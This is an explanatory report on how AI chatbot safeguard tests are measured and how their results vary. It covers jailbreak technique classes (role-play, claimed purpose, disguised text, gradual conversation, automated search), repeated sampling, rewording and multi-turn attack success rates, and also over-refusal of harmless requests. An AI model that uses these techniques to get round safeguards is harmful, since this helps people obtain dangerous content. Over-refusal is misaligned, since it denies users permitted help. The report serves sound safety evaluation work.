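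They also tested how well an attacker could do without a jailbreak technique. They took the 160 plain prompts from a large comparison of jailbreak techniques by Chu and colleagues and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B at temperature 2. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best technique in the original comparison had scored 88% on this model with about the same number of attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

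The 83% figure can't be applied to the chatbots people use now. Llama 2 is an old model, temperature 2 is unusually high, the judge was not the one used in the original comparison, and several of the 160 prompts were not really harmful. But the method applies to any model, so researchers who give a jailbreak technique 50 attempts should show that it works better than 50 attempts with the plain prompt.

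Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar experiment on Llama 2 7B at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. None of three automated judges counted any of the 50 plain requests as a success on a single attempt. After 100 attempts at each request, a word-matching rule counted 100% of the requests as successes, a trained classifier 80%, and an AI model with detailed scoring instructions 50%. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

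Sending the same prompt repeatedly gives the judge, as well as the chatbot, more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100 would report a failure on 63% of prompts after 100 attempts at each, even if the chatbot never failed. The 83% may be too high for the same reason. Even so, the hand check suggests that repetition alone can get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

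In Larsen's study, 13% of the pairings of a prompt with a model produced full compliance at least once in 20 replies. In half of those pairings, a user could expect to succeed within about two attempts. A test with only 20 replies would have missed most rarer failures of the safeguards.

### What a run of refusals can rule out

A tester who sees no failures still can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians treat a value of p as ruled out if it would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

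(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

ChatGPT and Claude each refused all 30 direct prompts in November 2025. By the rule of three, 0 failures out of 30 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. Copilot's 0 failures out of 120 in September 2023 is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.5%.

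Both limits assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of failure. Repeats of a single prompt break this assumption because they share the same topic and wording. In Broadwater and Broadwater's results for Qwen 2.5, about 32% of prompts would have drawn an unsafe reply at least once in five attempts if each prompt had carried the same 7.5% chance. Only 13.5% did, because some prompts failed repeatedly. Repeating a prompt therefore reveals less about the chatbot as a whole than trying a new one.

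The 40 direct prompts that Copilot refused in September 2023 were again eight texts sent five times each. If the 40 attempts were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate for such requests would be about 7.5%. If instead the first reply to each text determined the other four, the test would amount to eight observations and the limit would be 31%, calculated with the full equation because the rule of three is too rough for so few observations. The right limit is somewhere between the two, but we can't work it out from the number of refusals alone.

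Repeated trials can answer the narrower question of how often one particular prompt succeeds. If a chatbot has refused a prompt 120 times in a row, that prompt probably succeeds less than 2.5% of the time under the same conditions. This limit may be too low because, as Broadwater points out, replies from a live service can share temporary conditions on the server.

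## How much does the result vary when the wording changes?

Most safeguard tests use only one wording of each harmful request, usually in plain English, and treat the reply as the chatbot's response to the request itself. But users ask for the same thing in many ways, and a chatbot that has refused one phrasing 120 times in a row may comply with another. In the best-controlled experiment so far, rewording changed the overall failure rate fairly little but considerably changed which requests the safeguards failed on.

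### One request in five wordings

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, the two public collections that Larsen also used. The requests concerned physical harm, cybercrime, fraud and violence. The researchers kept the original English and added four other versions of each request:

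- a paraphrase, made by translating the request into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back again
- a Chinese translation
- a mixture, with the English sentence kept but its noun phrases in Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question.

They prepared all the versions in advance, so every model received exactly the same text. Some earlier studies had asked the model under test to translate or rephrase the requests, which makes it hard to separate the strength of its safeguards from its skill at the task. Translation software produced three of the four rewordings, because chatbots tend either to refuse to rephrase harmful requests or to tone them down, and a language model produced the fourth, the indirect questions.

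Five models, all now well behind the best available, answered at temperature 0. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer had no model in the test. A person also labelled 185 of the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement between the person and the judge on unsafe compliance was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was almost as high for Chinese as for English.

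The table shows the percentage of the 370 requests that ended in unsafe compliance.

| Wording | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.9 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| Paraphrase | 13.8 | 14.3 | 13.2 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Chinese | 20.0 | 7.8 | 15.1 | 6.2 | 13.5 |
| Mixed English and Chinese | 19.2 | 6.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Indirect question | 6.8 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
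| At least one of the five | 25.1 | 27.8 | 20.5 | 12.4 | 16.8 |
| Safe in the original, unsafe in another | 6.2 | 13.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 9.2 |

Averaged over the five models, the failure rate stayed between 8% and 13% whatever the wording. To test each rewording, the researchers looked only at the requests whose outcome it changed. If wording made no difference, about as many outcomes should change from safe to unsafe as from unsafe to safe. When GPT-4o-mini received the requests in Chinese, 24 outcomes changed from safe to unsafe and two changed from unsafe to safe. This was the only statistically significant increase in the failure rate among 20 comparisons (four rewordings on each of five models). Five comparisons showed significant decreases, and the other 14 showed no significant change. Those 14 are weak evidence that wording doesn't matter, because a typical comparison involved only 26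 changed outcomes, too few to detect a moderate effect.

The models look much worse in the last two rows of the table. Between 5% and 13% of all requests got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other wording.

### How 14.9% and 27.8% can both be right

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 14.9% of requests in their original wording and on fewer in each rewording. Yet 27.8% of the requests failed in at least one wording, because some that were safe in the original failed when reworded. The percentages convert to 55 failures for the original wording, 53 for the paraphrase, 29 for the Chinese translation, 24 for the mixture and 27 for the indirect question. These 188 failures involved 103 different requests, 48 of which had been safe in the original wording.

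If the same requests had failed in every wording, the total would have stayed at 55. If failures had been independent across wordings, about 154 requests (42%) would have failed at least once. The real figure is about halfway between. Some requests tended to fail in several wordings, while others failed in only one or two.

The 14.9% rate is the better guide to how often someone who asks once, in plain English, will get harmful help. The 27.8% rate is more relevant to a user who keeps trying after a refusal, because it is the share of harmful goals for which at least one of the five wordings worked. For the same reason, it can't fairly be compared with another model's result for a single wording. The choice of rate can also affect how models rank. DeepSeek-V3 did worst of the five models on the original wording, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3 across all five wordings.

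Some of the extra failures might have appeared even without rewording, because five attempts allow more random failures than one. To test this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies differed in wording, but no request that had been safe became unsafe for either model (0 of 370). The rewording therefore almost certainly caused the new failures in these two models (9.2% and 6.2%).

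The researchers didn't measure the noise floor for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest increase, so some of its 13% could be noise. Larsen found mixed verdicts on 5–12% of prompts at temperature 0, although that study used smaller models and counted partial compliance as a separate category.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in Chinese also show why a count of refusals can mislead. It refused 71.4% of the original requests and only 58.6% of the Chinese ones, but its unsafe compliance also fell by about half. At least a third of its Chinese replies neither refused nor gave usable harmful help. The researchers limited every reply to 256 tokens, so some of these replies may have stopped before they reached the harmful part.

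Testing a single wording found, on average, 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five wordings, and testing three found 85%. These figures apply only to this set of five. Three of the rewordings used the same translation software, so they were probably more alike than real users' phrasings would be. More varied wordings might have found more failures.

### Small changes to a request that a model has just refused

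In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) used only malware-related requests that the model had already refused, 66 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o, and sent each one back to the same model in 25 variations. Some variations gave the model a role or made the request hypothetical, which overlaps with deliberate jailbreak techniques. Others changed the amount of detail, added a restriction or asked for something more abstract. Heverin classified all 3,274 responses by hand.

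Both models still refused about 95% of the time. But 32% of the requests to GPT-4.1 and 28% of those to GPT-4o got at least partial compliance for at least one of the 25 variations. If every variation had been equally likely to succeed, the figures would have been about 74% and 67%. Compliance was therefore concentrated in a minority of requests.

The type of content requested mattered more than the type of rewording. For ransomware text, such as the note demanding payment from a victim, rewording got past GPT-4.1's refusals in 24.0% of variations and GPT-4o's in 16.0%. For malware code, it never worked on either model. But requests for the code of a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, succeeded in 9.3% of variations on GPT-4.1 and 6.7% on GPT-4o. Keyloggers are executable too, so Heverin's contrast between text and executable code is too simple. The "over 20%"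 in the article's summary applies only to GPT-4.1.

Heverin didn't send the unchanged requests 25 times for comparison, so the study has no baseline for random variation. This matters especially when a test includes only requests the model has just refused. A request that succeeds one time in ten will usually be refused at first and so be included, and it may then succeed later for reasons unrelated to the new wording.

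*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It worded each of 115 tasks in five ways. On average, the models responded safely to all five wordings for 53% of the tasks and unsafely to all five for 21%. For another 25%, they responded safely to some wordings and unsafely to others.

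In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the share of requests that a model refused in some wordings but not others ranged from about 15% to 39%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 25%, which measures changes in whether the response was safe, not whether the model refused. The requests also differed, and ambiguous requests lie closer to the point where a model starts to refuse, so a small change in wording is more likely to change the result. Uppaal and colleagues ran the models they reached through an API at default temperatures and report no repeats of the same wording, so an unknown part of the 25% is due to chance. The scoring adds further doubt, because on a harm scale from 0 to 3, the AI judge differed from human raters by an average of 0.78 points on dual-use requests, compared with about 0.2 on clearly harmless or clearly malicious ones.

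As in Heverin's study, the kind of help requested affected the results. Models were most consistently safe when the user asked for a plan or procedure, and less so when the user asked for an explanation or troubleshooting. This may be because a step-by-step plan is easier to recognise as dangerous. A prompt set made up mostly of requests for plans or procedures could therefore make a safeguard look more consistent than it is.

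### Language, tense and tone

In 2023, researchers got GPT-4 to comply with about 79% of AdvBench requests by translating them into languages with relatively little text online. The effects in the 2026 experiment were much smaller, which Zhou and colleagues say is probably because models have become better at handling translated requests and because the earlier studies did not check whether the translations still asked for the same harmful thing.

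*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader comparison by public bodies from Singapore, Japan, the UK and several other countries. They tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages ranging from French and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

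Scoring errors could account for some differences of this size. The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Vij and colleagues used the human verdict when the two conflicted, but a tester who relied on the AI judge alone could mistake its errors for a difference between languages. Most results also come from a single run.

The Cantonese results resemble those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompts that got an acceptable response only in English were about as common as prompts that got one only in Cantonese, so the overall rates hardly differed even though the models failed on different prompts in the two languages.

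The effect of language seems to depend heavily on the model. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in all nine language combinations tested, while a Mistral model's refusal rate varied more. Smaller open models still refuse less often in languages with less training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) traces this to the models less often acting on the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which was still present in their internal activity.

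Translation can also make a model refuse more. When requests already contained jailbreak techniques, translating them into Bengali raised the refusal rate by 28 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 41 for Qwen 2.5 7B, according to *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026). This is probably because these small models are worse at following a long role-play in Bengali. A tester who used only such prompts might wrongly conclude that the safeguard was stronger in Bengali than in English.

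Anthropic publishes one combined rate for the seven languages it tests, which hides any differences between them. If each language had the same number of prompts, the 94.67% harmless responses that Fable 5.1 gave through the API could come from rates of about 97% in six languages and 80% in the seventh. There is no evidence that the real results are this uneven, but the combined rate can't rule it out.

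*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports the best-known result on tense. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% when the researchers put the requests in the past tense and allowed 20 reformulations of each. Much of that rise may come from the number of attempts. If every reformulation had a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, 20 attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Even 10% would be well above the 1% for direct requests, so tense probably did matter. In the same study, the future tense was less effective, and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse past-tense requests when its training included examples of them. There appears to be no published retest of tense on models from 2025 or 2026, so the 88% is weak evidence about current chatbots.

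There is even less evidence on politeness. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that a polite or rude tone had only small effects on the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on multiple-choice questions, and left its effect on safety to future work. Such accuracy is a poor guide to refusal, so it is still unclear whether saying "please" helps someone obtain harmful content.

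### Harmless requests that become refused

Rewording can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues applied the same four rewordings to 250 safe questions from XSTest, all of which contain alarming words or otherwise resemble dangerous questions. Each GPT model answered the original wording but refused at least one rewording for 6% of the questions. The figure was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek-V3.

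Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 produced these new refusals more often than new unsafe responses to the harmful requests. Rewording therefore seems to make a model's decisions less predictable in general, not just weaken its safeguards. The comparison is rough because the harmless and harmful requests covered different topics and the researchers measured the noise floor only on the harmful ones.

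Changing even one word can affect whether a model refuses a request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that eight small open models tended to refuse and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by no more than 2 points. The researchers sent every prompt ten times, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. But they had looked for the word that most influenced the model, so a random synonym swap would usually have less effect.

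Over-refusal also varies with language. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Testing the model only on harmful Punjabi requests would not reveal this.

Wording that should make a request seem more legitimate can instead increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when the prompt said that the request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. The effect persisted when the researchers paraphrased these explanations, but its size varied. The Swiss model Apertus refused 34 of 200 requests with one version of the lawyer explanation and 57 with another. *EmoRSS* (2026) found that emotional wording can also push harmless requests towards refusal, but found no consistent shift for harmful ones.

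An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a model treats similar requests alike. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tried to measure this with about 10,000 harmless prompts, consisting of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of them. But the researchers classed 41% of Mistral's refusals as seriously inconsistent with its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

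That hundredfold gap in the reported rate comes from a difference of only about 10% in the models' average scores. For every refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They then scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and its neighbours, using its internal representation of the words, its predictions of the next word and how predictable the text was to the model overall. They counted a score of 0.75 or more as serious. That cut-off happened to fall just above Mistral's average of 0.737 and well above Qwen's 0.670, so a much larger share of Mistral's scores reached it.

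The score also doesn't directly count how many paraphrases of a request the model answered and how many it refused, which most readers would expect a measure of inconsistency to do. The study identified refusals with a word-matching rule, which added some error. Anonto and colleagues are right that two models with the same refusal rate can differ in consistency, but a simple count of changed decisions would have been easier to interpret.

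### When is a reworded request still the same request?

When rewording a request changes a chatbot's decision, the change is a mistake only if both versions should get the same answer. For example, a chatbot should help someone find a weakness in their own computer system but not help someone who has said they plan to break into one, even though the technical task is the same.

Each prompt set in *OpenSafeIntent* deliberately includes this kind of contrast, with harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of one task. A model passes only if it responds safely to all three. GPT-5.4 and the much older Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety scores across individual prompts, but GPT-5.4 more often responded safely to all three versions of a task. Human reviewers confirmed that the three versions shared a topic and had the intended purposes, but they weren't asked about the paraphrases. The paraphrase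 may therefore have changed the meaning in some of the 25% of tasks whose verdicts changed.

Zhou and colleagues had an AI judge compare each rewording with the original and decide whether the harmful intent had survived. It had in 92–94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures, but in only 82% of the indirect questions, some of which had softened into abstract discussion. This makes indirect questions look somewhat safer than they are, since a model may have harmlessly answered a milder question. When the researchers excluded every rewording that had lost its intent, the share of requests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once fell only from 27.8% (103 requests) to 25.9% (96). If the check is sound, changes in meaning therefore explain little of the result. However, the same AI model judged both the intent and the responses, so if it misunderstood a request, both judgements could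 be wrong.

Automated similarity checks are weaker. Anonto and colleagues required a minimum similarity between numerical representations of the original sentence and its paraphrase. This can catch a paraphrase that changes the topic, but two sentences can be requests for quite different things even if they share a topic and most of their words.

Researchers can judge the intent of a reworded request correctly and still miss a change in what the user is asking the chatbot to produce. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) reports an experiment with 116 requests and eight models. When the researchers turned requests to carry out an act of misconduct into questions about whether the act was acceptable, refusals rose from 52% to 88%. The models still recognised more than 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct, so the rewrites would pass a check on their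 subject, even though they ask for a judgement instead of work. The result suggests that models often help with things they would condemn if asked. That is inconsistent, but it is different from answering the same request in two ways.

The change can also go the other way. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), the refusals disappeared when refused requests for usable content were rewritten as requests for an explanation. That may be what a good safeguard should do. The same problem affects Heverin's results, because some of the 25 variations asked for a high-level description with no working details. Heverin counted such descriptions as partial compliance, even where they might have been reasonable answers to the narrower request. A better check would compare what a fully cooperative reply to each version would give the user, and treat two versions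 as equivalent only if those replies would be about equally harmful.

Translating prompts is also difficult because the laws and customs that make a request harmful can differ between places. For the international test, a Canadian team translated prompts about copyright into Cantonese and judged the responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian copyright in the poem had expired at the start of 2016, so copying it there was legal and a response that helped was acceptable.

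## How much does the result depend on which jailbreak techniques are tried, and for how long?

Jailbreak techniques go beyond plain rewording, and no test can cover them all. In 2025 and 2026, testers who had hours to spend and could change their approach as they went got past the safeguards of nearly every chatbot they tried. The chatbots differed much more in how much effort this took than in whether it could be done.

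### Five classes of technique

Most techniques belong to one of five broad classes, and testers often combine them. The first class, role or fiction, includes fictionalisation and characterisation. Developers train chatbots to write stories and play characters, and readers expect the villain of a thriller to say villainous things. The chatbot therefore has to distinguish ordinary fiction from a story used to obtain something usable outside it, while its training to follow instructions makes it more likely to continue.

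A claimed purpose is a respectable reason the user gives for asking. Many requests are acceptable from one person and dangerous from another, and a chatbot usually can't check who is asking. Claiming a purpose can backfire, as it did with the small models that refused more often when the user claimed to be a lawyer.

Disguised text changes the form of a request, such as its spelling or layout, so that it no longer resembles the requests the safeguard was trained to stop. This works if the model can still understand the request. The text used to train models to read is far more varied than the text used to train them to refuse, so models can read some forms of writing that their refusal training didn't cover.

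A gradual conversation spreads the request over several messages, each harmless or only slightly worse than the one before, so a filter that checks messages one at a time may not block any of them. The model also tends to follow the direction the conversation has already taken.

Automated search uses software to produce many versions of a request, keep the most promising and vary them again. The attacker doesn't need to understand why a safeguard fails. As with repeated prompts, even a safeguard that stops 99.9% of versions is weak against a program that can try thousands.

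The November 2025 health-disinformation test is one of the few to compare direct prompts with jailbreak techniques on consumer products. Across the six platforms, 26% of direct prompts produced disinformation (47 of 180), compared with 49% of prompts using characterisation and 57% of those using fictionalisation. But the products behaved very differently. Gemini, for example, complied only when the prompt used a jailbreak technique. An overall success rate for "roleplay attacks" therefore depends mostly on which chatbots the tester included.

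### Four covert tests by the US government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and investigations for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released that November, reports that all four produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack.

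ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested four platforms only once each, randomly assigning each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted to some extent, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. GAO's testers got past these defenses with what the agency calls common techniques, and obtained a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

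GAO's judges checked whether the plans would work, not just whether the replies sounded harmful. They used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, and concluded that all four platforms had given enough information to plan and carry out an attack. Mascaro (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, that the plans still contained mistakes. One misplaced some roads and another overlooked an obstacle at the site. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but it was more concerned that the platforms had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

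One success is enough to prove that such failures are possible, but four tests are weak evidence of how often testers would succeed. If testers like GAO's had the same chance p of succeeding on any platform of this kind, they would succeed in all four tests with probability p⁴, which is below 5% when p is less than about 47%. A success rate well below one half is therefore unlikely for testers with this skill and this much time. The tests can't be used to rank the platforms, because each platform was tested only once and the scenarios were not all the same. GAO also did not say which platform produced each plan.

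The same exercise gives a very different result if one counts prompts instead of plans. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes GAO's discussion with one of the companies about more than 300 prompts. By the company's count, about a third received benign answers, a third received refusals and a third received replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. These categories cover all or nearly all of the replies, yet GAO got the information it wanted. Perhaps a few replies contained something dangerous, or answers that looked benign individually combined into a plan. Either way, the attack success rate could be close to zero per prompt and 100% per goal.

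Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but it said it could not verify GAO's findings and objected to the comparison between models. Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said they had improved their products since. GAO reasonably kept its prompts secret for safety, but this prevents outsiders from repeating the tests to check the companies' claims.

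### One message or a whole conversation

Cisco, a technology company that sells products for securing AI systems, ran a much larger test. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports how 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI responded to single messages and to conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Each model received 2,006 single messages. The conversations contained 6,986 attacks, about 466 per model.

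The table shows the attack success rate for nine of the models. The single-message figures for the three Nova models come from subtracting the published difference from the conversation rate.

| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
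| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Single-message attacks succeeded almost equally often against Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. In conversations, attacks succeeded least often against Nova and most often against Grok, out of all 15 models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also had similar single-message results, but attacks in conversation succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude. Buyers worried about persistent attackers would wrongly conclude from the single-message results alone that the models in each pair were about equally resistant.

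Many of Cisco's single messages already used jailbreak techniques, such as disguised text or a false identity, and the company deliberately included prompts with high success rates. The table therefore compares attacks in one message with attacks over several, and its first column does not show results for direct prompts. Plain requests would probably have produced lower figures in that column.

The effect of using a conversation instead of a single message is also uncertain, because the two halves of the test appear to use different requests. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice were the weakest areas on single messages. The conversations were sorted under other headings, including murder, branded content and attempts to extract hidden instructions. A model that blocks violent content more reliably than profanity could look worse on single messages for that reason alone, which might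 help explain Amazon's results. A better experiment would pursue the same goals in both formats.

The result also depends on whether attacks or conversations are counted. Cisco's rate for conversations is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the average conversation contained 4.8 attacks. If conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 were of average length, its 11.2% rate could mean that an attacker succeeded at least once in anywhere from 11% to 54% of them. The lower figure applies if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, and the higher figure applies if no conversation had more than one success.

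With about 466 attacks per model, a rate near 12% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or more if attacks in the same conversation tended to succeed or fail together. Six of the 15 models scored between 11% and 14%, so their order could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 11% and 88% is far too large for that.

Conley and Chang also divided the conversations into five strategies. Average success rates across the models ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. But within each strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. As in the disinformation test, the choice of model affected the result far more than the choice of technique. Testing only one technique is still not safe, because even the models with low overall rates varied noticeably between strategies.

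Cisco has a commercial interest in these results because customers who distrust models' built-in safeguards are more likely to buy extra protection. The paper also recommends more testing of the kind Cisco does, using Cisco's classification of attacks. This is no reason to dismiss the figures, and it doesn't obviously explain why Amazon's models did better in conversations. But Conley and Chang did not recheck the verdicts in Cisco's data. They tested the models without the filters and system prompts of consumer products, so the rates don't measure how ChatGPT or the Gemini app would perform.

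Some press coverage has mixed this study with other work. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* puts the 88% success rate in a headline about biological weapons. That figure is one Grok model's rate across all the kinds of content in the conversations, many of which had nothing to do with biology. The article also reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that Cisco obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, but Cisco's paper does not contain that claim.

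### How long does it take to get through?

When testers eventually get past every product's safeguards, the success rate no longer shows which safeguards are stronger, but the effort needed still can. The UK's AISI measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's part in this work, Xander Davies explains that a universal jailbreak must consistently produce accurate harmful information throughout a task that requires many exchanges with the model.

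In December 2025, the UK government reported that the time needed to find a way around a model's safeguards had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. The announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. An evaluation that reported only whether testers succeeded would not have shown the increase in time. Even after a 40-fold increase, the search can still be short, since one that took ten minutes would now take less than seven hours.

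Search times also depend on luck. Suppose that every hour of work has the same chance of success and that the newer safeguard is no stronger than the old one. If there is one search on each model, the chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is

1/(1 + r)

This probability is about 2.4% for r = 40, so chance alone is unlikely to explain AISI's result, even if it rests on a single search of each model. For r = 2 the probability is 33%, so a report that a new model took one team twice as long to break is weak evidence of progress.

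A search that finds no jailbreak gives only a lower limit on the average time needed to find one. If that average is m hours and the chance of success is the same in every hour, the chance of finding nothing in t hours is exp(−t/m), which falls to 5% when m is about t/3. Anthropic's outside testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, so on this assumption an average below about 330 hours is unlikely. But the time needed also depends on who does the testing. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak for the same model in a brief period of testing, perhaps because its specialists had more experience or better access. Published times mean little without a description of the testers and their access.

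GAO's 12-hour limit applied to a different task from AISI's. GAO's testers needed one usable plan from each platform, while AISI's specialists need a method that keeps working across a range of requests. GAO's task should usually be easier, so a chatbot that GAO got past in 12 hours isn't necessarily stronger than one for which AISI found a universal jailbreak in seven.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures effort by estimating how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI broke known techniques into their basic parts, recombined the parts with software and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. FAR.AI counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

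Breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards cost $58 across all subjects and $24 in cybersecurity alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000. By that estimate, breaking either model would cost at least 240 times as much as breaking Grok 4.5 across all subjects. A tester would have found all four models secure with a budget of $10 each, but would have broken Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with $300 each.

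These prices are for attackers with little expertise who use FAR.AI's software. More skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks on some models. The three-quarters rule also excludes partial failures, so a technique that worked on 70% of requests would not count. The prices cover only the search for a technique. Once someone shares it, others can use it for free until the developer blocks it.

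### Fixed lists and testers who adapt

A test with a fixed list sends every product the same requests with the same techniques. Anyone with the list can repeat the test, and a developer can run it before each release to check that nothing has got worse. It also compares products more fairly, since the tester can't try harder with one than with another. Fixed lists can be very large. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 43,000 prompts, each a single message.

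Fixed tests can reveal large differences between chatbots even without elaborate techniques. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots on the same 18 scenarios involving users who seemed to be planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity gave practical help in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%.

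A few months later, GAO's testers obtained an attack plan from Claude as well as from the three other platforms. Claude may have changed in between, but the results would be compatible even if it had not. The 18 scenarios tested how chatbots treat users who reveal their plans, while GAO tested whether people who hide their purpose, read each refusal and try something else could eventually succeed. Real attackers can do all of this and will choose whichever technique works best on the product they are using. An average over a list of techniques gives equal weight to those that attackers would abandon after one attempt.

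Testers who adapt their attacks can also find weaknesses that a benchmark of known techniques would miss. For example, CyberScoop reports that government specialists working with Anthropic discovered a universal jailbreak so serious that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching the flaw. Anthropic said that giving the specialists deeper access could lead to more sophisticated discoveries, so differences in access are another reason not to assume that two teams' results are comparable.

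Adaptive tests are realistic but hard to repeat. The outcome depends on the testers' skill, patience and luck, and on when they decide to stop. Testers also learn as they go, so the last product they test may face better attacks than the first. Publishing a complete record would help others check the work, but it would also give attackers a working method. If GAO repeated its tests next year and couldn't get past the safeguards, it would be hard to tell whether the safeguards had improved or a different investigator had been less inventive.

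Cisco's conversations and FAR.AI's software fall between the two. Both let the attack vary within preset limits, so testers can treat each product similarly without relying only on prewritten prompts. FAR.AI's results are easier to compare across products because they show how much it takes for an attack to succeed, not only whether it does. However, its software still tests only combinations of known techniques.

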